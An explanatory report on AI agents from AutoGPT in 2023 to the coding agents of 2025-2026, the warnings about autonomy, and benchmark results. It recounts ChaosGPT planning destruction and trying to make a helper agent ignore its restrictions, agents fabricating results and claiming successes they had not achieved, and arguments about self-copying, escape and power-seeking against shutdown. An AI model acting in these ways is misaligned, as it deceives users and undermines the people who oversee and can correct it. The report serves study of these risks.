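# AI agents from AutoGPT in 2023 to the coding agents of 2025, and the warnings about autonomy

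## What an AI agent is, and the AutoGPT wave of 2023

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and continues towards a goal. In spring 2023 several free programs of this kind, most notably AutoGPT, let anyone with a computer and a paid OpenAI account give a language model a goal such as "increase net worth" and leave it to work out the steps. The programs drew huge attention but mostly failed. In the same months, researchers and officials were warning about AI that acts without human direction. By 2025, agents that write software or operate ordinary computer programs worked well enough for daily professional use, and the length of task they could finish was doubling every few months. Did the warnings of 2023 come too early, and did later events bear them out?

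### From language model to agent

A language model is an AI system trained to continue text. It can answer a question or finish a half-written computer program. Two models from the company OpenAI, GPT-4 and the cheaper, weaker GPT-3.5, powered most of the agents of spring 2023. GPT-4 had come out on 14 March.

On its own, a model only produces text, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next. Anything it should take into account must be in the prompt, the text sent with each request. The prompt and reply together must fit within a fixed limit called the context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A thousand tokens make about 750 English words. The basic version of GPT-4 had a window of 8,000 tokens, so the prompt and reply together could total about 6,000 words at most.

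A tool call is a command that the model writes as text and an ordinary program carries out. The prompt lists the commands the model may use, such as "google" followed by a search phrase. When the program recognises that command in the model's reply, it runs the search and pastes the results into the next prompt, so the model never accesses the internet directly. The software that does this is called the scaffold. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and it runs the loop.

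Autonomy is how much a system can do towards a goal without a person directing or correcting it. *Agents on the Brain*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, illustrates degrees of autonomy with a restaurant booking. A language model can name the best places in a city. An agent can find the highest-rated one with a free table and book it. An autonomous agent differs from that agent only in how much the user can leave unspecified. It can work out which restaurant suits the user's diary and tastes, then book for the user and a friend.

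### One cycle of AutoGPT

AutoGPT users began by giving the agent a name, a role and up to five goals, which the scaffold built into a long prompt. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), a blog post, reproduces a full copy from 18 April. In it, the agent is named "Entrepreneur-GPT" and its goals are to increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and develop and manage several businesses. The prompt then lists constraints: the agent's short-term memory holds about 4,000 words, so it should save important information to files immediately, and it will get no help from the user. After these are nineteen commands, including searching Google, reading a web page, writing a file, running code, starting a helper agent, doing nothing, and declaring the task complete. The prompt ends with a question about which command to use next.

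The model's reply had two parts in a fixed format. The first held its "thoughts": an idea, the reasoning for it, a short plan, a criticism of its own work and a summary for the user. The second named one command and filled in its details. The scaffold fed the thoughts back into later prompts, where they served as working notes. ReAct (short for "reason and act"), a technique from 2022 that was already familiar, also had the model write out its reasoning before picking an action.

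Then the program paused. The user could approve that one command, approve the next several in advance, type feedback or quit. A "continuous mode" skipped these approvals. *Auto-GPT*, the project's instructions, recommended against using it because the program might run forever or do things the user would never have authorised.

Once the user approved, the scaffold ran the command and collected the result. Maarten Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT* describes how the scaffold then converted the exchange into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects, and saved it in a database. For the next cycle, it looked up what the agent had done so far, had the model summarise it, and put the summary into a fresh prompt. In principle, this let a model with a small context window work on a very long job, since only the relevant past had to fit.

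Chen, who worked at Sequoia, spent an afternoon with the code and reported in *Exploring Autonomous Agents* that AutoGPT was little more than "a light prompting layer" on a loop with memory. Chen thought a plain file would have worked as well as the database.

### BabyAGI's task list

BabyAGI, the other famous program of that spring, was even smaller. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, created it after noticing people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for start-ups and wondering whether the whole business could run itself. According to Nakajima's description of the code, *babyagi*, the published script had 140 lines, 105 of them working code.

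BabyAGI kept an explicit list of tasks. In each cycle, the script sent the first task to the model together with the overall objective. It stored the answer, asked the model what new tasks followed from it, and then asked the model to reorder the list. Nakajima called these three requests "agents", although each was a single prompt with a few lines of code around it.

AutoGPT's plan existed only as text that the model rewrote in every reply, and each cycle ended in a command. BabyAGI's scaffold kept the plan as a list, and each cycle ended in more text because the first version had no tools. LangChain makes a popular toolkit for such programs, and its guide *BabyAGI* warns that without tools the program lists tasks but gets no concrete results from carrying them out. Nakajima's loop also ran indefinitely, while LangChain's version stops when the list is empty or after a set number of rounds.

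### A small job, and where it goes wrong

Suppose a user asks AutoGPT to find the three best-selling waterproof hiking shoes, compare their prices and save a one-page report. The run that follows is made up, but similar things went wrong in real runs in spring 2023.

The first reply looks excellent. The plan is to search, visit some shops, tabulate the prices and write the report, and the command is a Google search, which returns a page of links. In the second cycle the model picks a shop's web page and asks for the price, but the site refuses the connection. The model may just repeat the request instead of logging in or trying another shop, as a person would. Chen saw an agent meet this obstacle when it tried to open a tweet, got an error because it was not logged in, and could not work out how to proceed.

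A few cycles later, the model issues a command to read its notes from a file named "competitor_prices.txt", which does not exist. Chen's agent, which was meant to plan a daughter's birthday party, started the same way, by trying to read a file of the daughter's preferences that nobody had written.

By the twelfth cycle, the early search results no longer fit in the prompt. If the database lookup doesn't retrieve them, the agent may well research the first shoe again. Eventually it writes the report, inventing a plausible price wherever it found none. It then writes in its self-criticism that the research could be more thorough, and searches Google again instead of declaring the task complete.

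The model remembers nothing between steps, so the scaffold must resend the instructions, goals and history at each step, and the user pays for them every time. For GPT-4, OpenAI charged 3 cents per thousand tokens of prompt and 6 cents per thousand tokens of reply. A step that fills the window with 6,400 tokens of prompt and 1,600 of reply therefore costs 6.4 × $0.03 + 1.6 × $0.06, or about 29 cents. Fifty such steps cost $14.40, the figure New Atlas' *The insane promise* gave for a large job. That is cheap for a market report, but only if the prices in it are real.

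### The rush of April 2023

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small video-game company named Significant Gravitas, put AutoGPT on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023, sixteen days after GPT-4 came out. Nakajima had shown a first prototype of BabyAGI on Twitter on 28 March, and he released its code on 2 April. On 8 April three developers launched AgentGPT, which ran in a web browser without installation. Nine days later it had more than 280,000 users, VentureBeat reported. AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on GitHub on 21 April, according to Sequoia Capital. That was more than the programming language Go had collected, while BabyAGI had 12,000.

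Starring a project on GitHub bookmarks it with one click, and many people who starred this one probably never ran the program. The star count is therefore good evidence that people were curious about it, but a poor measure of how many used it.

The excitement was about two projects that called OpenAI's models over and over with well-chosen prompts. As Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* pointed out that month, neither had trained a model or made any deep advance in machine learning. The newsletter nevertheless described autonomous agents as the next "killer app" of AI, while comparing their maturity to that of self-driving cars in about 2015.

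Investors had been interested in the idea for some time. In a Fortune article, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, Kahn (2023) named two start-ups building commercial AI assistants. Adept had raised $415 million, and Inflection had raised $225 million and was reportedly seeking up to $675 million more. Kahn argued that two free hobby projects might now threaten them. Sequoia had invested in LangChain, whose toolkit people used to build agents, so it had a reason to be hopeful in its essays, which makes its frankness about failures more believable.

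### ChaosGPT

Less than a week after AutoGPT became public, someone used it to create "ChaosGPT", an agent told to act as a destructive, power-hungry and manipulative AI. A video posted on 5 April showed the agent at work. The Quint listed its five goals as destroying humanity, establishing global dominance, causing chaos and destruction, controlling people through manipulation, and attaining immortality. The user had also switched on continuous mode. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*.

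The agent searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb tested in 1961. It started a helper agent to research the subject further. The helper replied that it was focused on peace, so ChaosGPT wrote instructions meant to make the helper ignore its programming. When that failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching. It also decided to manipulate people through Twitter, though The Decoder noted that it planned to do so only by legal means. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, its effect on the world amounted to two tweets posted to an account with 19 followers.

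This was weak evidence of danger. The user supplied the malicious goal, so the episode doesn't show what a model would pursue if left alone. It did show that a model would adopt a murderous goal and plan towards it, including by trying to talk another model out of its restrictions, and that a member of the public could set this going at home. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, acknowledged that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to do harm, but worried that once some AI system could cause severe harm, it would take only one person to ask for it.

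Others took agents seriously without dramatizing them. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that it was "easy to imagine scenarios where they would be difficult to control", and that the most immediate risk was an unexpectedly large bill from OpenAI. Chen suspected that the popularity of agents had done more to spread fear of superintelligence than to bring it closer.

### What users found

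Journalists and hobbyists who tried the programs had similar complaints. Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware asked AutoGPT for a three-page website for a fictional design company. After 45 minutes and dozens of steps, it had produced three pages, but the home page described a team of experienced developers that did not exist. Piltch had asked for a privacy policy stating that the company collects no data, but the finished policy listed the kinds of personal data it might collect. In another session, on a Windows tutorial, AutoGPT reported that it would test the draft on a group of users and, ten seconds later, that it had used their feedback to improve the text, although there were no users.

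When Piltch asked BabyAGI for five tutorials, it wrote the first one on its list, replaced the list, and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had already covered. It repeated this until Piltch stopped it manually.

The New Atlas reviewer's most successful agent collected campfire songs. It found five and saved their words and chords, then spent about ten more steps browsing music websites for others. It had made 94 requests to OpenAI, costing about 45 cents, when the reviewer stopped it. Ordinary ChatGPT with a web-search extension answered the same request almost immediately, although none of its links worked. Other agents for designing a birthday card, finding news stories and managing a social media account produced almost nothing, and the last two got stuck repeating searches.

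In *You Shouldn’t Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, Chatterjee gathered similar stories from online forums. Some people had left the program running overnight and found it still repeating the same loop in the morning. One had spent $10 for nothing, and another wrote that AutoGPT had completed none of their tasks.

Some users also reported successes, but these claims need scrutiny. Joshua Browder announced on Twitter that AutoGPT, with access to Browder's bank account and email, had already saved $217.85, mostly by cancelling subscriptions and claiming refunds. Browder ran DoNotPay, a company that sells this service, and New Atlas suspected that DoNotPay's own software had done most of the work. In widely shared demonstrations where AutoGPT "made a whole website", the site tended to be just a contact form on a coloured background.

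Reports like these are good evidence of the kinds of failure that occurred. Strangers with different tasks, and in some cases different programs, described the same loops, forgotten goals and invented facts, and Richards's team had warned that AutoGPT was expensive and might do badly on complex real-world business tasks. But the reports can't be used to work out a failure rate, because each tester chose the tasks, usually ran each of them once, and judged the outcome by eye. Enthusiasts posted their best runs, and reviewers had good reason to keep the funniest ones. Some people used GPT-4 and others GPT-3.5, often without mentioning which. Researchers only later scored AutoGPT on fixed sets of tasks. Users also couldn't tell whether the model or the scaffold was at fault when an agent got stuck in a loop. Piltch and Chen both guessed that better models would help most.

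### How the wave subsided

AutoGPT's decline is less well documented than its rise, and the best evidence for it is the project's GitHub stars. AutoGPT gained its first 100,000 stars in about three weeks, or some 4,500 a day. When Grootendorst wrote, around the release of Meta's Llama 2 model in July 2023, the total was a little over 140,000, so the pace had already dropped to a few hundred a day. Roughly three years after the launch, Ecosyste.ms' *AutoGPT*, a page of statistics about the project, listed 178,271 stars, which puts the average for the later years well under a hundred a day. Any craze slows down once curious people have tried it, so the slowdown alone does not prove that users were disappointed, but together with the reviews it makes disappointment very likely.

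Richards's company raised $12 million in October 2023, after most people had lost interest, and turned AutoGPT into a platform on which customers build agents for routine business work. Nakajima's original script is no longer being developed. VIPS's *BabyAGI (Original 2023)*, an entry in a catalogue of agent software, describes it as poor at solving real problems but very good at showing programmers how to build an agent.

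## What was warned about autonomous AI in 2023, and what sceptics replied

Several of the best-known warnings about autonomous AI predate AutoGPT. Chan, Salganik and colleagues published *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) in February and later added AutoGPT to their examples. In March OpenAI attached a long safety assessment, called a system card, to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared on 22 March, eight days before Richards released AutoGPT. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 31,000 people eventually signed it.

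Longer papers followed. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued for government oversight of the most capable models. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind co-wrote both papers. In October, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for an international summit on AI safety, and noted that it did not represent official policy (UK government, 2023). The same month, two dozen academics issued a joint warning, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). The journal Science published their revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024.

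These texts combine four claims: that agents would become able to finish long tasks, that they might sustain and copy themselves, that they might act against instructions, and that safeguards take years to build, so work on them must start before the capability exists. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an agent might complete a month's worth of programming but have no means of paying for a server, or be able to copy itself but do so only when someone orders it to. Testing agents cannot settle the claim about safeguards, which depends on how fast people and institutions work.

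### Finishing long tasks

Chan and colleagues treated agency as a matter of degree. They argued that a system becomes more of an agent as it gains four properties: it reaches a goal without instructions on how to get there, it acts on the world with no person in between, it behaves as though it had a measurable objective, and it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. In their example of a literature review, a person with a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and takes the notes, whereas a more agentic system would need only the topic. A factory robot that runs for months unattended doesn't qualify, because it affects only the thing it makes.

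They expected more such systems for several reasons. AI that learns by trial and error had progressed from simple games to collecting diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. An AI called Cicero had reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Performance was improving predictably as developers added computing power and data. Businesses stood to save money by removing steps that needed a person, and armies might fear rivals whose machines did not wait for human decisions. Some of the ability could also appear without developers planning it. For example, telling a language model to think step by step had made it much better at multi-step reasoning.

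They thought more scaling would likely produce systems appreciably more agentic than those of early 2023. But they were not certain that researchers would overcome the obstacles to AI systems acting capably over long periods, and they did not claim that systems with significantly greater agency would come soon.

The UK government was more specific about the obstacles. Its paper named AutoGPT as the best-known agent and acknowledged that agents often got stuck in loops, could not correct themselves or failed at crucial steps. It attributed these failures partly to short context windows and a shortage of long tasks in the training data. Possible remedies included long-term memory, more data on long tasks, scaffolds that help an agent catch its own errors, and better ways of breaking a job into pieces. If developers supplied all these things and agents still got stuck in loops, the sceptics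 would have a much stronger case.

Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that better tools could also improve an agent with no change to the model inside it. Bengio and colleagues cited GPT-4 as an example. It was not an autonomous system, yet within months people had adapted it to browse the web, to design and run chemistry experiments, and to operate other software. AutoGPT was also an adaptation of this kind, which shows that attaching tools to a model was easy but did not guarantee that the resulting agent would work well.

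### Sustaining and copying themselves

Shevlane and colleagues used the term self-proliferation for a combination of skills. A model with these skills could break out of the computer system that holds it, through a software flaw or by winning over an engineer. It could earn money, perhaps from online piecework or ransomware, and rent computing power to run many other AI systems. It might also find ways to smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

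A UK government paper stated that no AI system had the ability it called autonomous replication and adaptation, although agents could perform some of the relevant tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* likewise stated that early versions of GPT-4 had been ineffective at it in preliminary experiments by outside testers.

Copying matters because it would defeat the simplest safeguard, switching the system off. Bengio and colleagues compared it to computer worms, which have long spread from machine to machine and avoided detection. The comparison is only partly apt, because a worm is small and runs on whatever computer it infects, while Anderljung and colleagues noted that the most capable models of 2023 could seldom run on consumer hardware. An escaped model would need a steady supply of specialised machines, and somebody would be paying for them or noticing the extra load. But a model doesn't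 need any skill to spread if people spread it. Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites.

### Acting against instructions

ChaosGPT planned destruction because its user asked for it, which is obedience. The warning about disobedience concerns agents whose users want something harmless.

Bengio and colleagues described two ways well-meaning developers could produce such an agent. Training rewards a model for a measurable stand-in for what its developers want, and the model can learn to score well on the stand-in without doing what they intended. Training also can't cover every situation, so a model that behaved well throughout training may pursue something else in a new one.

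OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* summarised an older argument. An agent cannot finish its task if somebody switches it off or if it runs out of money or computing power. The best plan for most goals therefore includes staying in operation and gathering resources, even when neither is part of the goal. It also includes preventing anyone from changing the goal. Researchers call this behaviour power-seeking.

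This reasoning is about the best plans. It applies to a real model only if the model is good enough to find such a plan and its training has not made it avoid plans of that type. OpenAI mentioned evidence that existing models could recognise power-seeking as useful, but recognising a strategy in a written answer is far from carrying it out. Shevlane and colleagues therefore distinguished capability (what a model can do) from propensity (what it tends to do), and wanted separate tests for each. As a rule of thumb, they advised treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if it were misused or behaved badly. To release such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance from propensity tests that the model would behave as intended.

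People could also lose control through competition, even if agents did their jobs well and never disobeyed. Bengio and colleagues warned that as agents become faster and cheaper than workers, companies, governments and armies that still pay people to check every decision would fall behind those that don't. The UK government added that taking control back would become more costly as the economy came to depend on such systems.

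The Future of Life Institute offered less argument than any of the others. It asked in its letter whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but the letter does not explain how the loss would happen and does not mention agents.

### Starting before the capability exists

Bengio and colleagues argued that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They reported that only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety, and asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to it. They also thought governments would need time to hire experts and build institutions.

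The reasoning is that if early preparation costs *C* and lowers the probability of a disaster by *p*, and the disaster would cost *L*, then preparation is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*. A small *p* can be enough if *L* is very large. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) later restated the point, saying that an event of low probability and very high severity can be as worrying as a likely one.

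If *L* is human extinction, almost any *p* will justify almost any *C*, so the formula no longer separates a sound warning from a fanciful one. The case for the proposed measures then depends on whether there is good reason to think *p* is more than negligible, and on whether the measures would reduce the danger.

*C* includes more than money. Anderljung and colleagues warned that premature rules could be based on a poor understanding of the technology and become difficult to change, delay safety research and strengthen the companies already in the lead. They thought requiring licences for the models of 2023 could be excessive. But they wrote that uncertainty about the best rules should not delay action, since oversight takes a long time to set up and AI was advancing quickly.

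### How soon, and how sure

The seven texts differ much more in how they treated time than in what they feared.

| Text | How soon | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | No date | Thought more agentic systems likely, large gains uncertain |
| OpenAI, *GPT-4 Technical Report* | No date | Called its tests preliminary; wanted further experiments on the released model |
| Future of Life Institute | No date for the danger; wanted the pause immediately | Put loss of control as a question |
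| Shevlane and colleagues | "Future systems" | Wrote of what could happen; cited a survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible this century |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Perhaps the next generation of models | Saw no sign of such severe dangers in current models; thought it prudent to assume the next might have them |
| UK government | Possibly "the not too distant future" | Reported that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect human-level AI within twenty years |
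| Bengio and colleagues | "Within the current decade or the next", for AI that outperforms people in many critical areas | Called this a possibility to take seriously |

Bengio had given a shorter interval elsewhere. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, quoted his view that people could lose control to rogue AI in "as little as a few years" without precautions. This was the near end of a range, not a forecast of the most likely date.

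None of these texts predicted that the agents of 2023 would work, so AutoGPT's failure did not refute them. Most of them also deserve little credit for forecasting what agents did later, because a claim such as "future systems may be more dangerous" would fit almost any year.

### The sceptics' case

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio and Hinton, argued in talks during 2023 that a system which produces text one word at a time cannot plan reliably, because its errors accumulate. If each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* words stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By the same formula, an agent with a 5% error rate per step completes fifty steps without a mistake only about 8% of the time.

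AutoGPT seemed to support the sceptics. It ran on GPT-4, the strongest model the public could use, and could take as many steps as the user would pay for. If a language model lacked only a loop and some tools, AutoGPT should have worked. But the steps it failed at were often easy ones, such as noticing that it had already run a search. The problem therefore seemed to be the model's limited ability to keep track of a plan and recognise a mistake, which a longer prompt or a better database would not fix. Officials at the November summit read the evidence similarly. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) reports that participants in the session on loss of control noted that current systems were relatively easy to control, needed human prompting and generally failed at planning over time.

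Sceptics could also point out that researchers had been announcing imminent breakthroughs since the 1960s, and Chan and colleagues conceded that many of those claims had been too optimistic. They also discussed the point that AI systems already in use often do not work. On that view, the likely harm from agents is that they fail people who rely on them, and repeated failure ought to put customers off.

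Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied to the pause letter within about a week. They objected that it focused on speculative dangers and overlooked real ones, such as people's reliance on inaccurate tools and the security holes created by connecting a language model to email and other services. They also doubted that a pause could contain a technology whose methods were widely known and whose cost was falling. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that even very capable AI would take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations change slowly, and that this would leave time to adapt. Narayanan and Bengio were both on the panel that reviewed the UK's discussion paper.

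Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research group Google Brain, argued in October 2023 that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction to get rules that would burden their open-source competitors. That is a good reason to read proposals from industry closely. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked in industry, acknowledged the risk that companies would capture the regulator under their own plan. But the companies' motives are not evidence about what agents can do, and many of the people who signed the warnings were academics with no products to sell.

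### What the warners answered

Chan and colleagues accepted the technical difficulties but found them less reassuring than the sceptics did. They argued that companies were unlikely to wait for reliable agents, because hype and investment were pushing them to deploy systems whether or not they worked well. They cited earlier cycles of deployment and failure as evidence. The UK government noted that AI had recently exceeded expert predictions in many areas, though it had fallen short in others.

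LeCun's arithmetic can also support the other side. With an error rate of 5% per step, the chance of a faultless run falls to one half after about 14 steps. At 1% this happens after 69 steps, and at 0.1% after 693. Seemingly small gains in reliability would therefore turn a useless agent into one that finishes long jobs. The formula also assumes that every error is fatal. Programmers routinely make mistakes, see a test fail and fix them, and an agent that could do the same would avoid the exponential decline. AutoGPT could not do this in 2023. The main disagreement between the two sides was whether later models could learn to. AutoGPT's tendency to get stuck in loops could not settle it, because both sides would expect those loops from an agent that had not yet learned to correct its errors.

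Bengio and colleagues replied to the charge that their warnings distracted from present harms by saying that present and future harms often have the same causes and remedies, so society need not choose between them. This is partly right, because developers who learn to test whether an agent obeys its user will prevent both ordinary and extraordinary accidents. But ministers' time and research budgets are limited, and a country that spends them on the risks of self-copying AI has less for the faulty medical or hiring software already in use.

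Other critics worried that calling software an "agent" excuses its makers from responsibility. Chan and colleagues, who came from a research community that studies discrimination and other present harms of algorithms, took this seriously. They replied that a company can be held responsible for software that acts on its behalf, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does damage. They thought denying that software could act in unforeseen ways was riskier, because people might then hand over decisions without noticing.

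### What argument alone can establish

An argument can show that an outcome is possible, describe a mechanism that would produce it, and identify who would profit from bringing it about. The 2023 texts did this fairly well. They made it reasonable to expect that companies would keep trying to build agents, and they explained why a capable agent with an innocent goal might resist being switched off. Researchers also learned from them what to measure.

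The argument that power-seeking is useful for most goals doesn't establish whether a given model will do it once in ten tasks, once in a million or never. *SysAdmin* (2026) tested recent models on system administration tasks and estimated the rate of power-seeking at 0.28% for GPT-5-mini and 1.54% for GPT-5.2. When the researchers explicitly instructed another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to gain extra privileges and to persist despite signals to stop, the automated judge flagged all 40 runs. Nobody could have derived from the theory that power-seeking would be rare without a request even though a model could readily do it when instructed.

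The sceptics' argument also depended on facts about particular models. Errors compound as a matter of mathematics, but the error rate and the ability to recover from errors can both change with the next model.

### Two meanings of "too early"

People who say the 2023 warnings came too early may mean that the warners got the date wrong. This can be checked against events only if a warning included a date. Someone who expected AutoGPT to run a business by the summer of 2023 was too early in this sense. Bengio and colleagues could hardly have been too early, because they allowed for anything up to two decades.

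Sceptics may instead mean that the people who gave warnings wanted action before there was anything to act on. LeCun made this complaint to the BBC in June 2023, comparing demands to make human-level AI safe to asking somebody in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Turbojets did not exist yet, and engineers later made them extremely reliable by working on real engines.

Whether action is premature depends on how long the safeguard takes to build. If useful tests for dangerous agents take three years to develop and such agents arrive in 2026, work must start by 2023, even though nothing dangerous exists yet. If the agents arrive in 2043, the same work can wait until 2040 and will be better informed. Someone who warned about these agents could therefore be right to start work despite misjudging the date. Even with an accurate date, they could still press for rules that fit the wrong technology.

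The turbojet comparison also holds only if society can learn from crashes. Aviation did, and although many people died, the industry survived. Those who fear an irreversible loss of control argue that AI will not allow society to learn from failure in this way. For them, the lack of a finished system to study is a reason to start with measures that don't require one. Bengio and colleagues proposed requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches set capabilities and relax if progress slows. They also proposed "if-then" commitments, in which companies announce what they will do if a dangerous ability appears. Such measures impose little burden if the ability never appears, and nobody has to predict when it will.

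The pause was much harder to justify in 2023. Its drawbacks would all have been immediate, while the letter neither dated nor explained the danger it was meant to address, and six months is short compared with the years that safeguards take. The House of Lords Library recorded that even in October 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's Security Service, listed autonomous AI that evades human control among "potential future risks". McCallum wanted to scope out the threat, but said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

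## Fixed-task tests, from AutoGPT's scores to the agents of 2026

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. When every system attempts the same tasks, researchers can compare failure rates, which they could not do with the anecdotes of spring 2023. AutoGPT received its first benchmark scores in June 2023, about two months after its release.

### AutoGPT's own scores

In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) tested AutoGPT on two existing benchmarks. WebShop is a simulated online shop with about 1.2 million real Amazon listings, where an agent can search, click, go back and buy. In one task, the user wants a folding storage box in faux leather that is easy to install and measures 60 by 40 by 40 centimetres. A purchase succeeds only if the product, its features, the chosen options and the price all match the request. ALFWorld is a text game about household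 chores, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop.

With GPT-4, AutoGPT succeeded in 24% of 50 shopping tasks and 48.5% of 134 household games. With GPT-3.5 it scored 12% and 7.5%, and with Anthropic's Claude, 14% and 8.2%. A simple rule that always bought the first search result succeeded in 6% of the shopping tasks. Small models that earlier researchers had trained to imitate expert demonstrations of these tasks scored 22.7% and 30.6%.

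The small lead over the trained shopping model could easily be chance, because 24% of 50 is only twelve purchases, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 14% to 37%. The household result is much firmer, since GPT-4 won 65 games and GPT-3.5 won ten with the same software around them.

GPT-3.5 also bought the wrong thing more often. It bought something in 86% of the tasks, and 14% of those purchases were correct, while GPT-4 bought something in 68%, and 35% were correct. This fits early users' complaints that their agents reported successes they had not achieved.

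Yang and colleagues gave AutoGPT easier conditions than its ordinary users did, so a user who typed in "increase net worth" could not have expected it to score 24%. The researchers offered it only the few commands each task needed, with one to three worked examples, and it did poorly without the examples. They also stopped it after 20 steps in the shop and 35 in the games.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, November 2023) tested work closer to what people wanted from an assistant. Its 466 questions are simple but tedious for a person, and each has one short correct answer. The co-authors included LeCun and a member of the AutoGPT team. In one question, the user wants the number of patients who enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne and the bacterium *H. pylori*, as listed on a US government health website. The question's writer took eight steps and eight minutes to find the answer,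 which is 90. A program compares each answer with the stored one, and almost any difference counts as an error.

The questions come in three levels, according to how many steps and tools they take.

| Correct answers | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
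| GPT-4 Turbo, no tools | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4, no tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |

Over the whole test, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins (add-ons for jobs such as web browsing) scored about 15%. AutoGPT's results work out to 22 correct answers, or just under 5%, compared with about 4% for GPT-4 without tools and 7% for the newer GPT-4 Turbo, also without tools. AutoGPT's loop, memory and web access had added almost nothing to its score. It was also slower than people, taking 7.6 minutes for a Level 1 question compared with their 6.8.

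The researchers chose the plugins for each question, so the 15% reflects some human judgement about how to approach the task. The human score leaves out questions that turned out to be ambiguous. Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT's settings for calling GPT-4 had held it back, and they wanted a new evaluation.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, October 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, including GAIA, using common software to run and record the tests. AutoGPT was not included. The team included Kapoor and Narayanan, who had criticised the pause letter in 2023. The best GAIA entry on their public leaderboard that autumn was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored about 75%, five times the 2023 record. The model still got about a quarter of these simple look-up questions wrong, so its answers need checking.

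### What the coding and computer-use tests involve

SWE-bench, released in October 2023, is the best-known test of coding agents. It pairs bug reports from twelve open-source Python projects with the fixes that programmers made. The agent receives a report and the code as it was before the fix, and must fix the bug. One report says that Django, a toolkit for building websites, accepted usernames ending in an invisible line break. The fix changes only a couple of characters in the pattern that usernames must match, but the agent has to find the right lines in a large code base.

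The scoring program then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some fail on the old code and pass only if the bug is fixed. Others check that the rest of the code still works. The agent gets no credit if any test fails. There is no human score for comparison, since every task comes with a fix that a person wrote.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. Three professional engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed clear and fair.

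WebArena, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in July 2023, tests agents on private copies of working websites, including a shop and a discussion forum. In one task, the agent must go through the top ten posts in a book forum and list those that recommend a single book. Depending on the task, the scoring program checks the agent's written answer, the address of the final page or the state of the site.

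OSWorld followed in April 2024 and covers the whole desktop. The agent sees the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard to do tasks such as updating a bookkeeping spreadsheet from a folder of receipts. A separate script for each task then checks the files and settings. The median task takes a person about two minutes.

### How fast the scores rose

| Benchmark | People | First published result | Later result |
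|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | – | 2% (October 2023) | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 33% (August 2024) | 95.5% (June 2026) |
| WebArena | 78% | 14% (July 2023) | 58% (January 2025) |
| OSWorld, later OSWorld-Verified | 72% | 12% (April 2024) | 85% (June 2026) |

The June 2026 figures are for Claude Mythos 5 and come from a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from Anthropic and OpenAI documents. Claude 2 scored the 2% on SWE-bench, where it had to write each repair in a single reply without running any code. GPT-4o scored the 33% using a scaffold. Much of the first jump therefore came from easier conditions and fairer tasks, as well as from better models.

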